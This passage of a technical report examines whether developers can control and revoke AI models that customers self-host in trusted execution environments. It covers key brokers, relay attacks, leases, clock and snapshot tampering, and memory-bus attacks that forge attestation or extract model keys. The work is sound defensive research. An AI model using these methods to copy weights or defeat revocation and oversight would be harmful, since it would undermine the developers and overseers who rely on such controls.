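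The guest runs a lot of code that could contain such a bug. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* specifies a locked-down version of Ubuntu, a full operating system, for the guest image. The GPU driver and the serving program add more code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component that the model doesn't need and auditing the rest.

They also warn that the finished program may not match the source code the auditors read. An attacker who breaks into the computer that builds the image can add a back door, and the developer would then approve the measurement of the corrupted version. The remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the code open to all parties, so that the customer can confirm that it doesn't leak their data.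 Open code also makes it easier for a hostile customer to search for flaws, though the customer could study the finished image anyway.

When the developer discovers a flaw in an image, it can approve a repaired one and remove the old measurement from the list of accepted measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the previous values so that operators can roll back if an update fails. But if the broker still accepts those values, a customer can boot the old image and use the published flaw to take the weights.

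### Relay attacks on attested connections

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Dubeyko and colleagues showed in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that many systems check evidence from one machine and then send their secrets to another. The systems they examined add attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, and exchange evidence during the handshake, the opening messages in which two computers agree on encryption keys.

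The attacker sits between a user and a genuine TEE. When the user asks for evidence, the attacker forwards the request to the TEE and passes back its answer. The evidence is real and fresh, so the user accepts it, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer. A nonce doesn't help, because the attacker gets the answer live instead of replaying an old one.

Designers had tried to prevent this by putting something from the connection into the evidence, such as the server's public key or a number from the opening messages. Sardar and colleagues tested seven such methods with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and proved all seven insecure. Van Lare explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the methods fail because the TEE produces its evidence before the key that will protect the user's data exists, so the evidence can't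 refer to that key.

The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and several suppliers acknowledged it. One of them, Privasys, changed its software in September 2026 to perform attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered two implementations vulnerable that month, including Meta's.

However, the attack has a demanding precondition. The threat model used in the proofs assumes that the attacker has obtained a temporary private key from the TEE's side of the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to carry out this sort of substitution. The attacker can use a live TEE whose evidence the user will accept, or copy a protected key out of a TEE and use it on ordinary equipment. Either way, the attacker must also be able to impersonate the genuine service.

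These studies mostly concern users who send private data to a server. In key release, the broker instead sends a secret, the model's key, to the customer's machine, and the customer is the potential attacker. One part of the attack is easier for a self-hosting customer, who already has a suitable TEE, than for an outsider attacking a cloud service, who may struggle to get access to one. The customer could have an ordinary program request the model's key, forward the nonce to the genuine TEE, and return the evidence. If the broker then simply sent the key over that connection, the customer could read it.

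The broker can prevent this by sealing the key, which means encrypting it with the public key in the evidence. Only the genuine TEE can then decrypt it, wherever the connection ends. WCM and the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic both do this. NVIDIA's outline specifies only "a secure channel", which an implementer would need to tie to the evidence just as carefully. Van Lare, whose company sells confidential-computing software, recommends giving a secret to each TEE that passes attestation and building later connections on it. That advice seems sound, but delivering the secret is itself a key release, so the secret needs the same sealing.

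Sealing still depends on the TEE's private key staying secret. Usually this adds little risk, because a customer who can read the private key out of the TEE can probably read the weights too. But if the virtual machine generates its keys from predictable numbers, a customer might work out the private key without breaking into the TEE. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which some random-number instructions could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't claim that anyone has used it to defeat attestation. But because a customer controls its own network, it could record the sealed key on delivery and try to open it years later.

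The relay finding is therefore a serious warning about how to connect a broker to a TEE, but a much smaller problem for a broker that seals its keys properly. Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. That ranking is doubtful for self-hosted models, because two physical attacks in the comparison have no score, and a customer with the server in its own building has the physical access to carry them out.

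### What confidential computing costs in speed

Confidential mode slows a large model by only a few percent. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, on its B300 GPUs. With inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), each GPU produced 2.0 percent fewer tokens per second with four simultaneous requests and 7.5 percent fewer with 128. With inputs eight times as long, the loss was 1.0 to 3.6 percent. At a 7.5 percent loss, a customer that would otherwise need 100 GPUs would need about 108.

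There are few independent measurements of how confidential computing affects performance on NVIDIA's GPUs, and NVIDIA has an interest in the results because it sells the hardware. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found almost no public measurements beyond those on single GPUs of an older generation. Their company, Tinfoil, runs all its models in TEEs, and they believe their own tests are the first public ones on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

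The older results are consistent with NVIDIA's. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) reports a loss below 5 percent for most typical requests, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU. This would explain why long requests slow down less, since the GPU does more computing per transfer. On processors without GPUs, Chrapek and colleagues kept the loss under 10 percent for two small Llama 2 models.

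The overhead may be higher on phones and similar devices. Abdollahi and colleagues found an overhead of up to 22 percent for Arm's version of the technology. They treat the figure as preliminary because they used a simulator, as no compatible chip existed, and counted instructions instead of measuring time.

NVIDIA's figures are for a model that is already running. Start-up takes longer because the virtual machine has to pass attestation and decrypt the weights, but a hospital that restarts its server once a month would hardly notice the delay. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason for a developer to ship unencrypted weights.

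### Who runs the key broker

A developer has the most control when it runs the broker on its own machines, because it can refuse a key at any time and sees every request. The customer, however, can lose access to the model by accident. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* specifies that the system must "fail closed", meaning that it withholds the key whenever a check doesn't succeed, and NVIDIA's tests check that it also does so when the key service is down. If a hospital's server restarts during an outage at the developer, the hospital will have no model until the developer fixes the problem.

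Many customers will want the broker in their own building for this reason, and NVIDIA's design allows this. The model provider loads its keys and release policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises. In the Kubernetes version, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves open whether the broker runs inside the customer's cluster of servers or elsewhere.

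If the customer's broker is an ordinary program on an ordinary server, the customer can read the key from the broker's memory without attacking the TEE, so the protection is lost. This weakness is worse than the one pirates exploit with fake Windows activation servers, because a genuine broker holds the secret that unlocks the product.

A better arrangement keeps the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, or runs the broker inside its own TEE. The customer then can't read the keys directly, but whoever administers the broker still decides which measurements it accepts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud account and gains access to the weights with a single edit to the policy. A customer's administrator could similarly approve an image that writes the weights to disk. NVIDIA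 does not claim to protect against a compromised key-release administrator, so if the customer's staff hold that job, the developer has to treat the administrator as an adversary.

The developer can reduce this danger by keeping the administrator's credentials and requiring its signature on every policy change, as WCM does with its jointly signed manifest. The broker's software needs attestation as well, or the customer could replace it with a version that doesn't check the signature. An independent company could also run the broker, which would help protect the customer from being cut off unfairly and the developer from having the customer rewrite the rules. Both would then have to trust that company, and its service would have to stay reachable.

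Even a tamper-proof broker on the customer's premises keeps releasing keys under the last policy it received. A customer could therefore disconnect the broker from the network before a new policy arrives and keep restarting the model.

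## Can permission to run expire on a machine that is offline?

A customer who disconnects an on-premises key broker can keep restarting the model because the broker's last instructions never expire. A lease fixes this by giving the permission an end date. To revoke the model, the developer stops renewing the lease, and the permission runs out even if the machine is offline.

Leases are a standard tool in databases and file systems. As Trach, Faqeh and colleagues explain in *T-Lease* (2021), the holder of a lease doesn't have to consult the party that granted it until the term ends. For a self-hosted model, the developer grants the lease and the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) holds it. The model can therefore run offline during the term, but revocation may have to wait until the term ends.

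### What a 72-hour lease allows

Suppose a lease lasts 72 hours and the machine renews it every 24 hours, which restarts the 72 hours each time. If the connection fails, the model can run for another 48 to 72 hours, depending on how recently the lease was renewed. The customer can therefore count on the model running through any outage of up to 48 hours.

If the developer decides to revoke the model just after a renewal, it refuses the next request, 24 hours later. The software could stop as soon as it receives the refusal, but a hostile customer would block the refusal, and the software would treat the missing reply as a network fault. The copy could then run for up to 72 hours after the developer's decision, plus any error in the machine's clock and the time the software takes to shut down.

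In general, a site is sure to survive any outage no longer than the length of the lease minus the time between renewals. Revocation can take at most the full length of the lease, plus clock error and shutdown time.

| Lease | Renewed | Outage the site is sure to survive | Revocation delay, before clock error and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| 72 hours | Every 24 hours | 48 hours | Up to 72 hours |
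| 90 days | Every 90 days | None | Up to 90 days |
| 120 days | Every 90 days | 30 days | Up to 120 days |

Renewing more often brings the revocation delay closer to the longest outage the site is sure to survive, but the delay can never be shorter than that outage. The software can't distinguish a broken cable from one the customer unplugged, so a dishonest customer can use any time it allows for accidental outages to keep running the model.

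An air-gapped site that renews by hand every 90 days needs a lease longer than 90 days, or the model will stop whenever a courier is late. A 120-day lease gives the site a month to spare. But if the developer discovers a dangerous flaw the day after a renewal, it may have to wait almost four months for the last copy to stop.

Renewing permission by hand is fairly simple. The machine produces a request containing a nonce, as it does for attestation, and an employee carries the request on a portable drive to a connected computer. The developer signs a reply that includes the same nonce, and the employee takes the reply back to the machine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something similar for AI chips, with licences on physical media and manual check-ins.

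The developer also has to decide when the new term begins. In T-Lease, the countdown starts when the machine sends its request, so if a courier's round trip takes three days, each lease loses three days. If the countdown started when the reply arrived, a customer could hold a signed renewal for months before starting the term.

### What has to happen when a lease lapses

If the software fails to renew its permission on time, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest requires it to stop serving the model and wipe its key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's article, OPAQUE's Siddique leaves it to the teams that deploy the manifest to connect this rule to the program that answers requests and to find a suitable time source. He also warns that a change of state in Python code doesn't prove that the memory was wiped.

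A program can mark itself "expired" and reject every request while the key is still in its memory. This is especially likely in Python, which copies data as it works and doesn't normally overwrite the copies afterward.

Wiping the key is also not enough if the decrypted weights remain in GPU memory. The safest response to a lapse is probably to shut down the whole confidential virtual machine and reset the GPUs, because the processor then discards the key that protected the machine's memory.

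An air-gapped machine that has to restart without contacting the developer must keep an additional, encrypted copy of the model's key on disk. Because this copy survives a shutdown, the software has to check the lease at every launch before decrypting it. Otherwise, the customer could bring the model back after the lease expires by restarting the server.

### Clocks that the customer controls

All of this assumes that the software can tell when 72 hours or 120 days have passed. Software normally gets the time from the machine it runs on, which the customer owns. Even a confidential virtual machine usually takes the date from its host computer.

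The easiest attack is to set the clock back. A lease set to expire on 1 June will never expire if the machine always reports a date in May. The customer can also slow the clock, so that the software counts one day for every two that pass.

A hostile customer could also pause the virtual machine. Trach and colleagues worry about a pause after software checks its lease but before it sends out a result, because the result could then appear after the lease has expired. That could corrupt a database, but for a language model it means one late answer. A pause is more useful to the customer for altering the clock while the software is stopped, or for running past the expiry date if the software counts only the hours it has been running.

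A customer can defeat even a careful record of elapsed time by restoring a snapshot. They copy the machine's disk on the first day of the lease, when the stored record shows 120 days left, and restore that copy shortly before the lease runs out, so the record shows 120 days again. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this because the old copy is authentic.

The processor's own timers are not much safer. Trach and colleagues compared five time sources on ordinary Intel-type computers and found that the operating system could control all except the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that keeps its own time. But the operating system carries messages to and from the TPM, so it can delay a reading until it is out of date.

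### Signed time and the service that Intel withdrew

A connected machine can get the time from a remote server. It sends a nonce, and the server signs the nonce together with the current time, so the customer can't forge the reply or replay an old one. The customer can still delay the reply, however. A reply stamped noon proves only that the time is noon or later, and the software can't measure the delay without a trusted local clock.

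Signed time is still useful as a lower bound on the date, since the software can reject any date earlier than the last signed date it received. An air-gapped site gets a new lower bound with each renewal. Between renewals, the machine has to measure elapsed time itself.

Intel once offered a trusted time service designed for enforcing time limits on machines that couldn't reach a time server. It was part of Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older kind of TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The time came from a separate management processor with a battery-powered clock, and the protected program could detect if someone had reset that clock. A companion service provided counters to protect stored files against replay.

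Server hardware never had these services, and Intel later removed them from all Linux-based platforms, including personal computers. Intel reports that some cloud providers use a remote time source for Linux servers instead, but a site with no outside connection cannot reach one.

### Measuring elapsed time inside the processor

T-Lease tries to measure time reliably with a timer that cannot be trusted. The timer is the processor's time-stamp counter, a number that increases at a steady rate. Trach and colleagues noticed that the machine's owner can tamper with this counter only while the protected program is interrupted. T-Lease therefore writes a zero into a part of memory that the processor overwrites at each interruption. If the zero is still there, the program has not been interrupted and its time measurement is valid.

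The owner might also have changed the counter's speed. T-Lease checks for this by timing a few instructions that generate random numbers, because the hardware behind them runs at its own fixed rate. The check is rough because the instructions took between 7,000 and 10,500 cycles in the team's measurements, so a counter that runs slightly fast or slow could go undetected.

Trach and colleagues then used a program to search every possible state of a simplified model of the system. They found that if an attacker can change clock speeds by up to 50 percent, the lease stays safe only if the granter counts a term three times as long as the holder's. In the worst case, the holder's clock runs at half speed, so the term lasts twice as long as it should, while the granter's clock runs 50 percent fast and counts three times the term in that period.

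The developer keeps its clock in its own building, so only the customer's clock poses this problem. If that clock ran at half speed, a 72-hour lease would last 144 hours, so the clock error can be as large as the lease itself.

T-Lease is a poor fit for offline machines because the holder has to renew its lease after every interruption. Even on test machines tuned to reduce interruptions, the operating system's timer could still interrupt the holder a hundred times a second. Renewing that often is practical when the granter is in the same data centre, but not when a courier carries the renewals.

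Newer processors give confidential virtual machines a better clock. AMD's Secure TSC, an option in SEV-SNP, fixes the rate and starting point of the virtual machine's time-stamp counter at launch, and the host's software can't change them afterwards. Intel's TDX protects the counter in a similar way. The counter also keeps advancing while the virtual machine is paused, so interruptions don't make it lose time.

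However, this kind of counter measures only the time since launch, not the date. If each launch started a new lease, the customer could restart the server every few months and run the model forever. The developer could require a fresh signed permission at each launch, but then a brief power cut would leave an air-gapped site without its model until a courier made the round trip. If the software instead saves its elapsed time to disk, the customer can roll it back by restoring an old snapshot.

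### Counters that only go up

A secure counter is a stored number that the hardware can increase but never decrease. The software raises the counter whenever it saves its state and records the new value in the saved file. After a restart, it compares the file's value with the counter and rejects a restored snapshot because the snapshot's value is lower. This protects files on disk, but hardware attacks that make stale data in memory look current need a separate defence.

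The counter has to keep its value when the power is cut, which limits where it can be stored. According to Intel, some cloud providers use the TPM for counters. A counter could also use a row of tiny fuses inside the chip, which can't be restored once burnt out. Petrie (2024) estimates in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each renewal uses one bit, a hundred would last about three months with daily renewals, or almost 25 years with renewals every 90 days. Fuses therefore suit long leases, which are the slowest to revoke.

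A counter also records the order of renewals, not how much time has passed. It can stop a customer from going back to the fifth renewal after installing the sixth, but if the sixth never arrives, the counter cannot show that the fifth has expired.

One solution is to raise the counter once for every hour that the model runs. The software should do this at the start of each hour, because otherwise the customer could cut the power after 59 minutes and that time would not be counted. This needs far more increments than fuses can provide, so it would have to use a TPM or something similar. Time when the server is off would also no longer count, so the lease would become a fixed number of running hours.

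### Budgets counted in operations

Researchers have worked out such budgets in most detail for AI chips, under the name "offline licensing". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner gets another licence. Offline licensing is meant to let governments disable smuggled chips or halt risky training, but the same idea could limit a single model.

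Petrie's design counts clock cycles, the basic steps of a processor. Each licence is a small signed file containing a number of cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for it, and rejects any serial number that isn't higher than the last one it used. It then records the new serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts down as it works. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

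In this design, the chip loses whatever remains of its current licence when the power goes off, because saving the remainder in ordinary storage would let the owner restore it repeatedly. An air-gapped site could keep spare licences to get through power cuts, and Petrie suggests that its staff could request them by emailing the chips' identity numbers. But the spares would also let a customer keep running after the regulator stops issuing licences. Petrie therefore proposes that the regulator issue more only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones.

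Permission that expires after a set amount of work, rather than on a date, almost entirely avoids the problem of clocks. Setting back the date has no effect, and a paused chip uses none of its budget but produces no answers. An attacker has to tamper with the meter that counts the work or with the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie proposes using several meters that check each other and having the chip discard its remaining budget if their readings differ.

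Petrie argues that physical attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This should reassure a government trying to prevent a huge training run much more than it reassures a developer trying to revoke a model, because a customer who wants to keep one model may need to defeat the meters on only eight GPUs.

Using a chip licence to revoke a model would also disable everything else the customer runs on the chip. A developer would more likely put the meter in the approved software and count answers or tokens. That meter would need a secure counter to keep its count across restarts, because a saved record of the remaining allowance would otherwise be vulnerable to the snapshot attack.

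The main weakness of a work budget is that it sets no expiry date. A budget meant for 90 days of constant use would last 900 days for a customer who ran the model a tenth of the time. This hardly matters if the developer is worried about unpaid use, because the customer has paid for that amount of work, but it matters a great deal if the model is dangerous. A customer could save the budget for a few harmful tasks, and finding one serious software flaw might take a tiny fraction of what a busy office uses in a month. Adding an expiry date would limit how long the budget lasts, but enforcing that date would again require a clock.

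### Licences bound to one device

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes tying licensed weights to a single computer. After an attestation check like a key broker's, the vendor sends the device a licence containing the key to the weights, sealed so that only that device's security hardware can open it. If the customer copies the encrypted weights to another computer, that computer can't unseal the key, and the licence won't work because it names different hardware.

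This limits where a model runs but not how long it can run. The licence as described has no expiry date, so the approved device could go offline and use the model indefinitely. A developer could add a date or a work budget, but the device would then need one of the clocks or counters described above.

The proposal also lists the TPM and Apple's Secure Enclave as suitable hardware alongside Intel SGX, but the first two aren't built to run a large language model. They can protect the key, but the computer would then decrypt the weights into its ordinary memory, where an owner with administrative access may be able to copy them. Vinjam and Narukulla suggest keeping the decrypted weights off the disk, but that doesn't prevent copying from memory.

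### Stopping by default and running by default

An offline machine can either stop by default unless it regularly receives permission to continue, or run by default until it receives an order to stop. Running by default is fine for a cooperative customer, who will install the order when it arrives. But a hostile customer can avoid the order by keeping the machine disconnected, so a developer that wants to revoke a model against the customer's will has to make the machine stop by default.

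Many of the customers who most want offline models have good reasons to refuse permission that expires without renewal. A hospital may need the model during a storm that prevents a courier from delivering the renewal. A navy can't deliver a renewal to a submarine that must stay silent. Any customer might worry that the developer will go bankrupt and leave nobody to sign renewals. Vinjam and Narukulla treat independence from the vendor as a main benefit of local AI. In their design, an outage at the vendor doesn't affect models already on customers' machines.

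Governments have a political objection as well. Pogorelec reports that the customers asking for frontier models on infrastructure they control include sovereign clouds, which keep data within one country's legal borders. If a foreign company has to approve every renewal, that company's government could order it to stop. A ministry that bought local hardware to escape such pressure would gain little from a model that needs these renewals.

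Such customers can also choose a different model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand towards informal channels and providers outside Western regulation. Most of its evidence concerns chip export controls and employees' use of banned AI tools, so it bears only indirectly on leases. But a ministry that dislikes an expiring model can download an open-weight one that nobody can revoke. The developer's advantage therefore depends on how much better its own model is than the open-weight alternatives.

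A lease of a few days poses much less risk to a bank with a staffed data centre and two internet connections. For customers in between, the developer can offer concessions, but each one weakens revocation. Slowing the model down after a lapse, instead of stopping it, would let a hospital keep using it during a week when it could not renew the lease, but a slow model can still give dangerous help. A sealed emergency licence for 30 days would extend a maximum revocation delay of 120 days to 150. An independent company could hold the power to renew in case the developer fails, but a court could order that company to keep renewing if it is in the customer's country.

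## Can a customer who holds the hardware get the weights out?

Key brokers, leases and work budgets all depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) that the customer cannot break into. Since September 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the main server TEEs from Intel and AMD, usually with home-made devices costing less than $1,000 and sometimes with no special equipment. A customer with good hardware engineers could therefore probably get the weights of a self-hosted model. The researchers did not copy a large commercial model in any of these experiments, but in several they forged the type of evidence that a key broker relies on.

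### A defence designed for cloud tenants

Chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where a tenant mainly worries about a dishonest administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host's software. Either could run any program on the server but would find it much harder to open the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who builds blockchain systems on TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. Server TEEs rely on the operator for this physical security, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail*.

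With a self-hosted model, the TEE has to keep out the operator. A bank running the model, for example, can open its server whenever it likes, replace parts and spend months studying it. It also controls the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.

Descriptions of the technology can make it sound more suitable for this job than it is. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* says that TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks", partly by encrypting their memory. Encryption does stop an attacker from reading the data by simply tapping the memory, but the newer attacks exploit patterns in the encrypted data, or interfere with it, without breaking the encryption.

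### Two gaps in memory encryption

A server's memory sits in separate modules, so data travels between them and the processor. Intel (2026) explains that its chips encrypt data before sending it to memory, while data inside the chip stays readable. An interposer is a small circuit that an attacker places between the processor and a memory module to watch or disturb this traffic.

One weakness is that the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, or scrambled value. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general formula:

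c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

In this formula, v is the value to store, a is its address and c is the ciphertext. The function T turns the address into a mask m, P encrypts with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The formula includes neither the time nor a count of earlier writes, so if the ciphertext at an address stays the same after a write, an observer knows that the value did not change.

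This can be enough to reveal a secret. If a program processes a secret key one bit at a time and stores each bit at the same address, the observer sees only two ciphertexts. The observer can read the whole key after working out which one stands for 1.

The processor also cannot check the freshness of data in memory, meaning whether it is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops the owner from adding a new line, the old one remains and still makes sense. An attacker who blocks a write to memory can therefore make a chip use an old setting after its firmware has tried to replace it.

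Chip makers accepted these weaknesses to protect more memory. Intel's older SGX technology for personal computers mixed a value that changed with every write into its encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, dropping that value was part of an effort to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, so they would not have fitted in the older design. Intel has since discontinued that design, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

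Intel offers an optional mode that stores a short check value with each block of memory. The processor calculates it from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, so it can detect a block that someone has altered or moved. But the calculation includes no date or counter, so an old block still passes if someone restores it along with its old check value.

### From WireTap to Skyfall

WireTap and Battering RAM, disclosed in autumn 2025, exploited these gaps on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail and DDRop did so on DDR5, which current servers use. Mior and Skyfall attack AMD's processors in other ways and need no interposer. All six require control of the server's software, which a self-hosting customer already has.

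| Attack | Further access needed | Cost of equipment | Hardware attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Memory modules | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | A key for signing attestation evidence |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Memory modules | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Access to SGX memory, and false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Memory modules | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
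| DDRop (September 2026) | Memory modules, briefly | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Access to TDX memory, and forged TDX measurements |
| Mior (November 2026) | BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | No interposer | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to memory, and forged attestation reports |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | None | No interposer | AMD SEV-SNP | Processor data, including a disk-encryption key |

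Of the two DDR4 attacks, WireTap only watched the memory traffic, while Battering RAM interfered with it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time WireTap needed to get a signing key at under 45 minutes. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which let an attacker replay old ciphertext or insert it elsewhere.

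TEE.fail is also a passive attack. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand supplies with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They used it to recover the key behind Intel's attestation from a machine with "UpToDate" status, the highest trust level, which let them sign evidence for any software running on any processor. According to the essay on physical integrity, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and the team forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification as "UpToDate".

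Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors, whose ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature does not protect against someone who taps the memory directly. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked even though the library's programmers had written the code to avoid timing differences that could reveal a key.

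The team got past NVIDIA's protection without having to break a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and used their forged Intel evidence for the rest. Their workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. One application they attacked was a front end for a language model.

DDRop goes further by discarding selected writes before they reach the memory. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop's interposer runs at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and do everything else in software. The $159 figure excludes research and assembly, but the team has published its designs, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the release includes the attack code.

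On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and then put the original data back. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working. The virtual machine kept running, and its attestation status didn't change. A customer could presumably copy a model's weights this way after a normal start-up, and the key broker's log would show nothing unusual.

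The team also started its own virtual machine and replaced the machine's measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's optional integrity mode blocks the debug attack but not this forgery, because the attacker is tampering with their own virtual machine.

The Mior attack interferes with an AMD server during start-up, when a security processor on the chip fills in a table that records who owns each part of the memory and what they may do with it. Researchers at ETH Zurich diverted some of these entries, so part of the real table stayed blank and the hypervisor could change its protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that they could then read and alter a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that contained the measurement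 of a harmless one.

They tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from the Zen 5 generation. They think that Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but had no setup for changing the BIOS on those machines. The attack's requirements would be a serious obstacle for most intruders, but a customer who bought the server already controls the BIOS and the graphics card.

Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, needs only control of the hypervisor. According to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own summary, it recovers data left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data inside the chip. The team obtained a disk-encryption key, the same type of secret as the key to a model's weights, from a test virtual machine. However, they had changed that machine's operating system to pause at the right moment, which a customer couldn't do to an approved image without changing its measurement.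 The team says a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to step through the unmodified program until the key appears.

AMD has produced fixes for both attacks, but the attacks follow a series of similar flaws. Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, also gave a malicious host access to protected memory and let it forge attestation without opening the server, according to Tom's Hardware. *Staleus* (2026) gained read and write access inside an AMD virtual machine that had passed attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation keys on EPYC Milan, an older AMD processor. A developer should probably expect more such flaws during the years that a customer keeps a model.

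### Forged evidence is enough to get the key

A customer can get the weights either by reading them or their decryption key out of a genuine TEE's protected memory, or by forging evidence so that the key broker accepts an ordinary program as an approved TEE.

Forgery works because the broker relies on the evidence alone. Suppose a customer has extracted an attestation key from a chip. An ordinary program generates a key pair and requests the model's key. It sends evidence containing the approved measurement and its own public key, signed with the stolen attestation key. The broker finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the right measurement, so it sends the model's key, encrypted for the program. The customer can then decrypt the weights and save them to an ordinary disk.

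Sealing the model's key, the defence against relay attacks, doesn't help here because the customer created the private key that opens the sealed message.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft on Secret Network, a blockchain system whose computers keep a shared master key inside TEEs. According to the essay on physical integrity, the WireTap team used forged attestation to join the system's test network and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets. Chuang and colleagues instead extracted one computer's private key from its TEE and used it to obtain the master key.

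Forgery may also let the customer avoid tampering with the server that runs the model. The customer could use an attestation key from any processor of an accepted type, such as one in a second-hand machine. The broker can prevent this by accepting only specific chips, but the customer could then attack one of those chips.

A customer has to forge evidence while they are still entitled to the model, because the broker will refuse even a perfect forgery once the developer has disabled their key. Reading works for as long as the model is running, including the days or months between the decision to revoke it and the end of its lease. At an air-gapped site, reading might even work after the lease has expired, because the machine's disk holds an encrypted copy of the key that its TEE can decrypt.

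A developer who plans for revocation therefore has to consider extraction before any dispute begins, because a customer who expects to lose access has a strong reason to copy the weights early. The developer may see only an ordinary request for a key.

### Attacks on the weights themselves

Some researchers have recovered weights without the key. HyperTheft (2024) exploited the deterministic encryption in AMD's SEV, the technology family that includes SEV-SNP. Yuan and colleagues recorded when ciphertexts repeated as a model ran, then trained a second neural network to turn this record into weights for a substitute model. The substitute performs the same task as the original, but its weights are different.

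Yuan and colleagues carried out the attack without querying the model or knowing its structure, and for simple tasks they needed a record of only one run. They generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which were 77 to 97 percent accurate in tests.

These tests involved sorting inputs such as photographs or chest X-rays into categories, or predicting a number. A large language model has far more weights and must produce long, coherent answers, in which small errors can build up. A substitute that sorts inputs correctly 77 percent of the time may still be useful, but it is much less clear that the same method could produce a working copy of a frontier model.

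*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) used the pattern of memory accesses to recover weights from a model running inside SGX. This pattern can depend on the numbers the model is processing. The model ran on TensorFlow Microlite, software for very small devices, so the setup also differs greatly from a language model spread across several GPUs.

A customer who wants a large model would more likely try to extract its key. The key is tiny and unlocks an exact copy of the weights, so a model's size gives it almost no protection. Doing most of the computing on GPUs doesn't help much either. In NVIDIA's design, the key and the decrypted weights pass through the virtual machine's memory before the weights reach the GPUs, so breaking the CPU's TEE can be enough to get the weights.

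### Why the chip makers don't plan a fix

AMD and Intel treat interposer attacks as outside the scope of their products. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. It gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to researchers who had reported an attack that requires access to the motherboard.

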